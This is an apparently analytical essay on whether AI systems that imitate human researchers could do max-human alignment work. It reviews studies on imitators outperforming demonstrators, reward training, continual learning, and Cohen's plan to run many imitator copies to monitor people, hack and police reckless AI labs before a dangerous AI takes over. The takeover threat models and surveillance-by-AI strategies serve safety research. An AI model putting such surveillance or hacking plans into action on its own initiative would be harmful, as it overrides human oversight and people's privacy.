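Imitators can nonetheless outperform everyone they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in transcripts of online chess games. Each model saw only games between players up to a set rating, and was given no reward and no rules. They measured each model's strength in 300 games against a standard chess program. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached about 1500.

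Imitation in the strict sense can't produce this. Suppose $k$ players face the same positions, and $f_i$ gives the probabilities with which player $i$ chooses each move. A perfect imitator of the whole group learns the average of these, $\bar f$, so its expected score $R$ is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

The models did better because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. At a temperature of 1, a model samples moves in proportion to the probabilities it predicts. Near 0, it almost always plays the likeliest move, which works like taking a majority vote among the players. Suppose each player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among six worse ones. An imitator that samples will also find the best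 move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the likeliest move will find it every time, because each of the worse moves is played only 10% of the time.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the model that learned from players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and lowering the temperature acts like a vote among them, which removes blunders that most of them wouldn't make.

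Low-temperature imitation can't remove mistakes that most of the demonstrators share. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, the imitator will fall into it every time. The method also helps less when the demonstrators are already good. A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, failed to surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that this group's moves varied less, and they think this is probably why. They also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

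*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* adds two routes. In that paper, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on paragraphs about a fictional world, written by simulated experts, so that it couldn't already know the facts. They first reproduced the voting result. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

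The second route relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Take two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be how well $a$ does on question $x$, and let $g_a(x)$ be the probability that a text about $x$ comes from $a$, and likewise for $b$. An imitator that simply samples can beat both of them only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

For a model to outperform each of the people it imitates without a change in sampling temperature, the people who are better on a question must also tend to be the ones who write about it. Lawyers write most of the text about law, and chemists most of the text about chemistry, so a model trained on everybody's writing can answer legal questions better than a chemist and chemistry questions better than a lawyer.

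The third route is to combine what different people know. One expert might know which laboratory built a program, and another might know where that laboratory is, while nobody knows where the program comes from. A learner biased towards simple explanations may learn the two facts and a way of combining them more easily than it could memorise every combined answer. It can then answer questions that none of its demonstrators could.

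An imitator of many alignment researchers could therefore know the literature better than any of them and make fewer careless mistakes. This would be useful and would bring it closer to the max-human level. But it would repeat the mistakes the researchers share, and there may be many of these in a young field with few experts. Combining two known facts is also a much smaller step than making the kind of discovery that takes a person years of learning.

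### What reward adds in mathematics

The most detailed recent comparisons use competition mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer, so developers can reward a base model for correct answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open Qwen3 models this way, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The table gives the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts.

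| Attempts | 4B base | 4B reward-trained | 8B base | 8B reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

Training with reward nearly doubles the smaller model's success rate on a single attempt, but the advantage is gone by 256 attempts. This is because a base model that solves a problem only 1% of the time still has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts.

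Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that a reward-trained model uses lines of reasoning its base model could already produce. In their view, current methods of reward training make a model more reliable within the base model's limits, and often narrow those limits. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results.

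The other side of the dispute points out that under the standard method, a model that fails every attempt at a problem earns no reward, so training gets no signal from the problems that most need a new idea. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned progression of training problems, can give a model abilities that its base model lacks. It proposes that reward has added an ability if the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solves in the same large number of attempts. If the answer depends on how developers train, Yue and colleagues' findings describe the methods they tested and don't set a permanent limit.

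The test is imperfect because answers in this contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some successes in 256 attempts may be lucky guesses. The difference between adding an ability and making one reliable can also matter little in practice. If all 20 steps of a job must be right, a worker who gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such jobs, while one who gets each right 99% of the time finishes 82%.

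Leike measures the safety tax by the extra computation needed to catch up, which can be roughly estimated here. With a perfect checker, the smaller base model needs four attempts to match one attempt by its reward-trained version (20.8% of problems solved against 19.8%). Its answers are about half as long, so it writes about twice as much text in total, a tax of about 100%. Without a checker, the user needs another way to choose an answer. Taking the most common of 16 base answers solves about 17% of the problems, still slightly below a single reward-trained attempt, even though the base model has written about eight times as much. The difference is only a few problems, but imitation clearly needs much less computation with a perfect checker, which most alignment research doesn't have.

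Zhang, Lu and colleagues also looked for the source of the improvement. They had the base model generate text, but at each step they compared its top-ranked next token (a word or part of one) with the reward-trained model's. Where the two differed, they used the reward-trained model's token. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement on single attempts.

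The reward-trained model begins nearly every answer with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the improvement. The later substitutions added more than that, and simple rules couldn't reproduce them. The reward-trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang, Lu and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its success rate fell from 10% to 4.5%. In the successful answers they examined, about three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, so looking for signs of reflection would not have identified the important ones.

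This fits the worry about a training method that penalises every word by the same formula. Most of what the base model writes is good enough, but a few of its choices lead to a wrong answer, and training on prediction alone puts no extra weight on getting those right. Reward does more here than average out errors. Making the model favour its own likeliest answers, a method related to the low temperature that helped in chess, recovered only 18–27% of the improvement on easier problems and no consistent share of it on the contest problems.

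The combined system also solved 67.5% of the contest problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model. The base model solved 61.6%, but the combined system's lead over it was too uncertain to be considered established. The result shows that a reward-trained model's choices can be more useful than its own results suggest, though Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't take it as proof that reward creates new lines of reasoning. The combined system's answers were more varied than the reward-trained model's, but the study doesn't establish that this is why it solved more problems.

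It's unclear how much of this applies to AI systems that imitate humans. The models are small by 2026 standards. The comparison doesn't include a model tuned on records of people solving problems, which would be closer to a human imitator than a base model is. The base models were also presumably trained on a lot of AI writing, so they aren't pure imitators of people.

Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger model, can give it new ways of reasoning. Distillation is imitation learning with an AI as the demonstrator, so imitation can extend a model's abilities if the demonstrator has abilities the model lacks. But the argument that an imitator is safe because people don't cause extinction doesn't apply when the imitator copies an AI.

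In alignment research, training only on imitation should give up the least capability on work that nobody knows how to score, such as arguments about how a future system will behave. A system trained with reward has less of an advantage there, unless the habits it learns from training on mathematics carry over. The loss should be larger in programming and experimental work, where rival developers will also use reward most heavily.

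### How closely do today's models resemble people?

The safety argument needs a model that copies people closely, and the leading models are some way from doing so. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models the same instructions and questions that people had received in 258 psychology experiments. The experiments test everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, what somebody wants, or how an object will move. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so the study measures whether a model answers as people do.

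Its main measure is $R^2$, the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's average answers. A value of 1 means the model's averages rise and fall exactly in step with people's. To estimate the highest realistic score, Wu and colleagues split the human participants into two halves, compared the halves, and corrected for their smaller size.

| Type of experiment | Best model | People compared with people |
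|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models did better, but scores rose much more slowly than in mathematics, science and programming over the same two years. After Wu and colleagues accounted for size, newer open models were no closer to people than older ones on text or images. One explanation they offer is that current training suits tasks with checkable answers, which many of these experiments don't have.

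The models don't seem to differ from people simply because they are better. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy. In those, people averaged 79% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference small enough to be chance. The better Gemini did relative to people in these experiments, the more closely it resembled them. Bad human data doesn't seem to explain why the models differ from people either. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers matched the original ones with an average $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

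A model can also match the average person without behaving like any particular one. When Wu and colleagues repeatedly asked a model the same question, its answers hardly varied, so to compare the spread of opinion they had to ask the models to describe how people's answers would be distributed. A model that imitates people poorly may still be decent at forecasting their behavior. For example, it may correctly predict that a third of people would refuse an offer, yet accept the offer every time it is asked.

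These figures probably understate what deliberate imitation could achieve. Most of the 50 models are presumably tuned assistants, and Wu and colleagues didn't train any of them on people's answers before the test. The experiments also use single questions with no back-and-forth, unlike most work.

Tuning seems to do the most damage in longer interactions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with versions that the same developers had tuned to be helpful, usually with example answers followed by training on human preferences. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in games lasting several rounds. In one game, players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In another, a seller who profits from every sale describes products to a buyer, who gradually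 learns whether to trust the seller. For each decision, Shapira and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to each option, then checked how well these probabilities tracked what people did.

The base model did better than the tuned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The result held across all 23 families of models and didn't depend on the wording of the prompt. The advantage grew with model size in three of the four kinds of game. In the first round, before the players had any history, the tuned models did better in the three games where Shapira and colleagues could check. From the second round on, the base models did better, by 82 comparisons to 4 in bargaining.

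The tuned models also did better on games people play only once, by 57 to 14, and on choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning pulls a model towards behaviour people approve of. In simple one-off choices, what people do is fairly close to textbook advice. Over several rounds they bluff, hold grudges and punish each other, and a model tuned to be fair and cooperative predicts too little of this. The people in these games played against language models, mostly without knowing it, so behaviour between two humans could differ somewhat.

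The tuned versions combine several kinds of training, so the study can't separate the damage done by reward from the damage done by example answers. But anyone who wanted to copy a researcher over weeks of work, including how she reacts to a colleague who has let her down before, would have reason to start from a base model and train it on records of her. They would then have to give up the tuning that developers use to make base models helpful and the reward training that made the small models much more reliable at mathematics.

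## Can an imitator learn and discover as a human researcher does?

A researcher starting a difficult project usually doesn't know how to do it yet. She reads, tries things and misreads the results, and after a year or two she has ideas she couldn't have followed at the start. Continual learning means lasting gains like these, made over weeks or years of work. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a system trained only by imitation can't learn this way. In a 2025 exchange with Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher whose plan for safe AI relied on pure imitators, Byrnes said pure imitation carries a "horrific capability tax" because the imitator doesn't keep learning as the person does.

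If he is right, an imitator cannot reach the max-human level, because much of what a superb team would discover in five years depends on what it learned in the first four.

### A copy of one moment

Byrnes set out the argument more fully in 2026. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Anything that improves with practice has one procedure for choosing its next action and another for making lasting changes to itself. A neural network changes its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A person's brain changes the connections between its cells.
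2. These changes build on one another and can go a very long way. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, starts with random moves and ends up far stronger than any human.
3. Once developers have trained an imitation learner, they freeze its weights and put it to use.
4. After that, only the record the network reads and its temporary calculations can change. To go on imitating a teacher that is still learning, the network would have to reproduce in those calculations what the teacher does by changing its weights millions of times.
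5. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could manage this. It would consider every possible program, find the teacher's learning algorithm and run it. Real training considers only what one network of a fixed design can compute, and settles on the closest match.
6. In practice, the only way to find out where millions of steps of a learning algorithm lead is to run that algorithm. A developer who does this has added a second learning process and is no longer relying on imitation.

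Byrnes therefore expects a language model to be good at imitating Joe today, and also Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. He doesn't expect it to imitate the learning Joe does during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to Joe spending years building a field nobody has written about. He allows, though, that a future model might match what a group of geniuses could do in one minute, because people hardly learn anything in that time.

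The argument depends on the claim that a frozen network can't approximate the teacher's learning process well enough, and Byrnes doesn't prove this. One reader objected that ten years ago the same reasoning would have seemed to rule out AI doing eight-hour programming jobs, which involve understanding unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that such a job requires a human to learn, but not a system that has already read billions of lines of code and can combine what it knows in new ways. That may be true, but it makes his claim harder to test, because he can attribute almost any success to combining familiar ideas.

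### The AlphaZero test

He did offer Wyeth a test with a clear outcome. Developers train AlphaZero at chess until its rating reaches 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on that entire improvement, using any of AlphaZero's earlier versions they like. Finally, they freeze the transformer and see whether it can continue the improvement to a rating of 3500.

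Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 3500 should win about 99.7% of the points against one rated 2500. AlphaZero could make up that difference by playing millions more games against itself. Byrnes feels very strongly that the frozen transformer could not.

He agrees that copying AlphaZero at any one rating is easy. But the record contains few if any of the moves that set a 3500 player apart. AlphaZero finds them through search and self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, adjusting about 30 million weights as it goes. The transformer is given the outcomes of this procedure and would have to infer the procedure from them, then continue it without changing any weights. It could predict that the next version will be slightly stronger without being able to predict which moves that version will play.

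Byrnes thinks researchers are in the same position. Over the past century, people have gone from knowing nothing about technical alignment to having a confused understanding of it, through a process in their brains that he thinks centrally involves reinforcement learning. Their writing records the progress so far. To reach a clear understanding, an imitator would have to continue that process past the end of the record, as the transformer would have to in chess.

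A model trained to predict human writing has a better chance of picking up general methods of learning than one trained to predict AlphaZero's history, because human writing shows millions of people learning thousands of subjects, while AlphaZero's history shows one learner mastering one game. But the model trained on human writing has a less complete record to learn from. Developers can save every version of AlphaZero, while most human thinking, as Yudkowsky objected, goes unrecorded.

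Wyeth first called the claim that the transformer would reach 3500 "certainly false". After Byrnes clarified that he also meant future imitation methods, Wyeth said it would work, provided the imitator had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero does.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thought Byrnes overestimated how hard it is to put search inside a network. Any algorithm can be written out as a sequence of steps, and a language model can continue a sequence. Gwern used Go as an example.

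1. The model writes out the board, which has 361 points, with an estimate of the value of a move at each one. This takes several hundred tokens, so a model that can read 200,000 tokens at once has room for about 200 boards.
2. It writes out the boards that would follow from the 14 most promising moves, and from the 14 best replies to each. That makes 210 boards.
3. It judges the final positions and works backwards to correct its first estimates. If move 4 turns out better than it looked, the model might raise its value by 0.01.
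4. It trains on the corrected board, so that next time it predicts the better estimates straight away. Then it moves to a later position or starts a new game.

Byrnes replied that he didn't particularly disagree. His claim was that something has to change the model's weights, and training on the corrected board does that. With the weights frozen, the written search could still improve each move, but the model would lose the corrections once the text grew too long for it to read, and it would begin later games no stronger than before.

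Gwern's proposal shows that a language model could improve itself without a separate search program. But the model would learn from its own search and from who wins, without a demonstrator.

### Imitating the learning itself

Wyeth's main reply is that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. He agrees that current models don't do this well, but he blames their algorithms and perhaps the narrowness of their data.

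He also thinks the problem matters less than it seems. The systems he fears most can handle situations unlike their training, and he expects somebody will have to solve continual learning before such systems exist. The solution would then probably work for imitators too, and if nobody finds one, there is much less to fear.

Byrnes doesn't think the second method has to follow from the first. If no human had ever played Go, an imitation learner would have had nothing to copy, but AlphaZero would have learned the game anyway. Our ancestors invented language without hearing anyone else speak one. Wyeth conceded that developers might find a method of continual learning that doesn't transfer to pure imitation, but he saw no reason to think this was the most likely outcome.

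Wyeth and Byrnes came closer to agreeing when Wyeth described the system he had in mind. Its training would still reward only matching a human over long periods, but in use it would keep updating itself, either by changing its own weights under a rule it had learned through imitation or by using a very rich internal memory. Byrnes restated this as a search in which designers write down a large family of learning algorithms and imitation training finds the one that behaves as Joe does while Joe is learning. He agreed that this could work in principle if the family includes human learning.

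Writing down such a family is the hard part. Byrnes says that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms settle only about 100 bits' worth of choices, far less than the source code of one such algorithm contains. He expects that getting a machine to learn as people do would require working out how the brain does it, and that imitation would contribute little.

This leaves Wyeth with a dilemma. If the imitator's weights stay frozen, Byrnes expects it to stop making lasting progress. If a separate learning process supplies the progress, imitation only partly shapes the system, and the argument that pure imitators are safe no longer applies to it. Byrnes gives the example of a system that learns Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts. If its developers then let it keep learning with the score as its reward, it will soon stop being kind to the ghosts, because kindness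 earns no points.

The dilemma is convincing when the added process is reward. Wyeth's own design is harder to dismiss, because imitation would also have selected the learning rule. But Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on training to remove any behaviour that distinguishes the imitator from a real person, and training can do this only over the period the human records cover. If those records follow people for two years, training has never compared the system's tenth year of learning with a person's. Wyeth says it isn't clear what a correct imitation of a human over 1,000 years would be, since no human has lived that long.

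Developers would also learn less from tests before release. As Byrnes points out, nobody can know how good a learning system will become at breaking into computers until it has studied the subject for a long time.

By 2026 Wyeth was less worried that a new kind of algorithm would be needed. He said he had made worse predictions by taking the weaknesses of current models too seriously, and he now leaned towards thinking that occasionally retraining a model on its own reasoning would be enough. Byrnes counts this as real continual learning, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could use it to develop new concepts. Even if the retraining worked, it would be distillation from an AI, which the safety argument doesn't cover.

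### Networks trained on records of learning

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried a small version of what Wyeth describes. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many simple tasks and saved everything each learner did, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the learner's next action from a stretch of this history long enough to show improvement. Finally, they froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks.

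One task took place in a dark room, a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal. The learner received only its own position and a reward on reaching the goal. Each attempt started from the centre and lasted 20 steps. The frozen transformer began badly and improved from one attempt to the next. It needed between two and four past attempts in its input to become nearly optimal. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to improve, because experts never have to search for the goal.

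So imitating learners can produce something that imitating experts doesn't. The transformer needed less experience to improve than the original learners had, although those learners ended up slightly better.

A critic of the paper pointed out that the transformer may have learned much less than a general method of learning. Once an attempt has ended in a reward, the record contains the exact location of the goal, so the transformer needs only a simple rule, which is to wander until it gets a reward and then go back to the same place.

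Laskin and colleagues' most interesting result for Wyeth's side came from a different task, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among ten slot machines with unknown payouts. The good machines were nearly always odd-numbered in training and nearly always even-numbered in the test. The transformer still did almost as well as the rule it had learned from, which favours machines that have paid well or haven't been tried much. It had evidently picked up some of the rule and not just a preference for odd numbers. But this rule only has to track a few averages and counts, while AlphaZero has to adjust millions of weights.

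Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, worked out what a perfect imitator of this kind would do. Let $x$ be the history so far, $a$ the next action and $M$ a possible task. The imitator chooses $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_M P(M\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,M)$$

Here $P(M\mid x)$ is the probability that the task is $M$, given the history $x$, and $P(a\mid x,M)$ is the probability that the original learner would choose $a$ after that history in task $M$. In effect, the imitator infers the task from the history and then acts as the original learner would.

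This partly supports Wyeth, because a perfect imitator of a learner keeps improving as the learner would. But the formula applies only to histories that the original learner could have produced in the training data. AlphaZero's games above 2500 are not among those histories, so the formula doesn't determine what would happen in them.

Ma and colleagues mainly wanted to solve a practical problem. Processing long histories takes a lot of computation, so developers usually drop the oldest part. Their system instead compresses the older history into a small memory. They trained it on slot-machine tasks with an interruption of 50 useless steps in the middle, and it handled interruptions of 100 and 200 steps as well as the original rule did. A transformer with the same short window but no such memory lost what it had found and had to explore again.

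In a harder version of the dark room, where the learner has to find a key and then a door, the original learner's poor performance limited the imitator. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this problem in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* by giving more weight to histories that show steady improvement. A developer could do the same with records of human researchers, but someone would have to judge which researchers were improving.

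Byrnes has suggested a more direct test of this approach. Researchers could cut off the training data well before the original learner reaches its best, then check whether the imitator surpasses the best play in that data. Laskin and colleagues' experiment can't show this because each learner was trained until it stopped improving. Byrnes read three papers on the subject and thought none of them showed an imitator finding a strategy that its teacher hadn't used. One reader offered a later paper as a counterexample, but withdrew it after realising he had misread a graph.

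Another reader reported a small success after training a network on 50-step records of a slot-machine learner. The network kept learning up to step 100, past the end of the records, but this was the simplest kind of learner. Together, these experiments show that a frozen imitator can find out which of many similar possibilities it is facing, over tens to thousands of actions. A researcher does something like this when she spends an afternoon tracking down a bug. The experiments don't show an imitator learning a new field.

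### Could a model learn a new subject by reading?

Language models do learn something from their context, the text they can read at one time. Byrnes proposes another thought experiment to find the limit of this learning. A model is trained on human writing with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it could neither develop the subject further nor answer hard questions that the books don't answer.

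Byrnes bases this claim on how transformers work. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. The concepts in linear algebra build on each other, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. Byrnes thinks there are too many such steps to fit into the available layers. After producing a token, the model begins again with the same weights, so the textbook makes no more sense than it did before. A student who spends months with the same book learns as she reads, and pages she couldn't follow at first become easy.

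The main objection is that a model can write notes to itself. It could work out what a matrix is, write a short explanation, and then build on that explanation to learn the next concept. The notes carry information from the last layer back to the first, though only as words. Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's own notes only add more of them.

This reply seems too quick, because an explanation fitted to what one reader has just failed to understand can help far more than a general one. But the person who raised the objection agreed that current models are bad at this, and wasn't sure that training on prediction would ever produce the skill. He thought reinforcement learning could produce it, by rewarding explanations that turn out to help. A pure imitator has no such training, so it could only learn the skill from people, who write their notes for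 readers with human memories.

No one has run the linear algebra experiment, but Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ran a similar one, described in *Introducing talkie*. They trained language models almost entirely on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They then showed the models a few functions in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test.

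These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best answer, the model had seen a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly but steadily as the models grew.

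The experiment is unusually relevant to human imitators because hardly any of the training text can have come from an AI, though it did include a little later material, some of it about Roosevelt's presidency. But the experiment is only weak evidence for Byrnes's view. The largest model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. According to its download page, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, it can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or a few pages, so a textbook would not fit. An intelligent person from 1930 might not have got much further after a few minutes with the same examples.

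Larger models can read much more, but they can't necessarily use what they read. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, had experts write 500 documents containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen before, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a new product. The documents come with 1,899 tasks. One model, tested without the documents, solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so its existing knowledge was not enough. With the documents, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on the tasks closest to research, which involved finding laws in experimental data or working inside a simulated environment.

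Those models are about a year old, and newer ones may do much better. Some of their errors also came from ignoring the document or not following instructions, so a low score doesn't always mean a failure to learn. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) separates failures to learn from other failures more carefully. It found that open models could form an internal representation of a new pattern and still fail to use it in a simple task. The best commercial reasoning models couldn't use new patterns reliably either.

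These tests all use material a model can read in seconds or minutes. The scores are relevant to months of research mainly because someone who can't use one new idea is unlikely to build a second on top of it.

### Keeping notes

For longer jobs, developers often let a model save notes and read them later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts this in symbols. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $s$ everything stored outside them, and $e$ a new experience. When the weights are frozen, learning is the update

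$$(\theta, s, e)\;\rightarrow\;(\theta, s')$$

Only the stored material changes, from $s$ to $s'$. Byrnes wouldn't call this continual learning in the full sense. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of facts from 1,000 textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up the safe energy for a laser pulse, but he wouldn't know what a laser was.

Even so, notes help with tasks a model already mostly understands. One system, ReasoningBank, writes down general lessons from its successes and failures, with a language model judging which was which. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), it improved results on web browsing and programming tests. An imitated researcher could use notes like these to remember that an experiment failed and why.

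Notes become harder to use as they accumulate. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that written lessons go out of date, repeat themselves and contradict one another, and proposes storing experience as working code instead. A survey, *From Storage to Experience* (2026), reports that letting notes pile up without limit makes agents worse, because a mistaken note leads to further mistakes. People have the same trouble with their notebooks, but a researcher who has understood why an old idea was wrong can remember it instead of looking it up each time.

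This evidence comes mostly from short tasks, and presumably from models trained partly on reward. It makes it plausible that notes could keep an AI that imitates humans useful for days or weeks on a project built from known ideas. Nobody has shown a frozen imitator working on a problem for months and developing concepts that were missing from its training. How much this limits an imitator depends on the research. One of Byrnes's critics thinks AI research can still make plenty of progress with existing concepts. Those concepts could also allow plenty of progress in testing known safety methods, but they are less likely to do so in the parts of alignment that researchers still find confusing.

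Developers can make learning last by updating a system's weights while it is in use. Cursor, which makes programming software, has done this as often as every five hours, using reinforcement learning on its users' sessions. The developers of a human imitator could instead retrain it regularly on new records of the researcher it copies. It would remain a pure imitator, but it would learn each new concept only after the researcher had worked it out.

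## Could many fast copies do enough before a rival deploys something stronger?

If a developer keeps retraining an imitator on a researcher's latest work, the imitator will always be slightly behind her. But the developer could run thousands of copies at once, each working much faster than a person. The 2019 exchange between Cohen and Dai began with a plan to use this advantage against reckless AI projects.

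### Cohen's plan for policing AI

In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Cohen asked whether enough AI imitators of humans could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, either by helping the world to coordinate or by policing it. To collect training data, he would put groups of people in houses with a computer that showed them pictures, videos and other material and recorded what they typed. They would take turns at the keyboard so that whoever was typing was rested. The imitator would learn from many households, and its operators could choose which household it copied for each job. Possible jobs included monitoring computers and individuals, writing code, earning money, managing other imitators, and hacking.

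He added that even if all this worked, somebody would have to convince every serious AI laboratory to stick to imitating humans, which he thought would be neither trivial nor hopeless.

Cohen estimated how many copies a careful team could run in time from $f$, the ratio of its computing power to that of the leading reckless team. He assumed that the reckless team's AI would have to learn to predict people, and then train somewhat further, before it could take over the world. If the two teams use similar methods, the careful team should have a working imitator in less than $1/f$ of the time the reckless team needs to build a dangerous AI. Alternatively, it could divide its computers into $f$ equal parts and run a separate learner on each. It would then have $f$ imitators at about human level when the reckless team's AI became dangerous.

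The estimate depends on the disputed claim that a dangerous AI must model people about as well as an imitator does. If a cruder model is enough for it to do damage, the reckless team finishes sooner and $f$ copies may not be ready.

But the estimate leaves out a large advantage that Cohen also pointed out. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so after training, the same computers can run many copies. Suppose a developer trains an imitator on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so in principle the same chips could then generate about 450 billion tokens a day. If a copy working at human speed uses 100,000 tokens a day for its thoughts, notes and actions, the chips could run 4.5 million copies. The real number would be lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than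 they train on it, but it could still be far above 20.

Cohen was less sure how many copies the plan needed. He was confident that 7 billion would be enough, because monitoring seemed to take the most labour and that number would allow about one monitor for each person on Earth. He thought this left some room, since one monitor could realistically watch ten people. He thought further discussion could plausibly convince him that 1,000 was enough, or that ten could earn the money for rapid growth, but he wasn't ready to defend a number that low.

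The high and low figures imply different plans. A thousand monitors couldn't watch everyone, but a thousand skilled inspectors might manage to watch the few organisations that own enough chips to train a leading AI model. Someone with legal authority would have to let them in, so the smaller plan relies on governments to achieve what the larger plan attempts with more labour.

### Growing the number of copies

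Cohen suggested that the imitators could pay for their own expansion. Some would earn money, the team would spend it on more computers, and those computers would run more copies. How far this goes depends on the doubling time and on how long the team stays ahead. If the team has a lead of $L$ months and the number of copies doubles every $D$ months, the number grows by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

For example, an 18-month lead with a doubling time of six months allows three doublings, so 1,000 copies become 8,000.

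Both of these values look generous for a leading AI company. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has been growing about 2.2-fold each year, doubling every ten or eleven months. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an assessment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that US companies usually lead each other by only a few months and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months.

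| Lead | Growth if copies double every 6 months | Growth at 2.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 18 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |

The last column also suggests how small Cohen's $f$ could be. If a company's lead comes only from getting computing power three months before its rival, $f$ is about 1.2, and his simple rule gives the company a single copy. A careful team would therefore need to rely almost entirely on the computers freed up when training ends.

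Growing from 10 copies to 1,000 would take almost seven doublings, and growing from 10 to 7 billion would take 29. If the number of copies doubles every six months, the first takes more than three years and the second nearly 15. At OpenAI's pace, the first takes about six years and the second about 26.

OpenAI's growth is an imperfect guide because it depends on investors and chip supply rather than on what imitators could earn. A small team could rent existing computers and might grow faster at first. Better software could also lower the cost of each copy. If that cost halved every year while computing power grew 2.2-fold a year, the number of copies could grow about 9-fold during an 18-month lead. But expansion gets harder with size. Epoch AI's best guess is that each further tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it. On current trends, a company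 would own a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but these delays would push that back to around 2035.

Dai objected that rivals would grow too. A reckless team could earn money with a system that needs less computing power than an imitator, and start its own doublings. Cohen replied "Good point" to one of Dai's objections, apparently this one.

Suppose the careful team starts with four times as much computing power as the reckless team and doubles it every year, while the reckless team doubles its own every six months. The reckless team will catch up after two years. If both grow at the same rate, the careful team only keeps its original advantage. Growth therefore favours the plan only if imitators earn more per computer than the systems they compete with, or if the careful team finishes its work before the difference in growth matters.

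### How much faster would research go?

Research may be a better use for the copies than watching people, because it doesn't require a monitor for every ten citizens. The copies would have to finish a particular body of work before a rival deployed something dangerous. But their output wouldn't grow in proportion to their speed or number.

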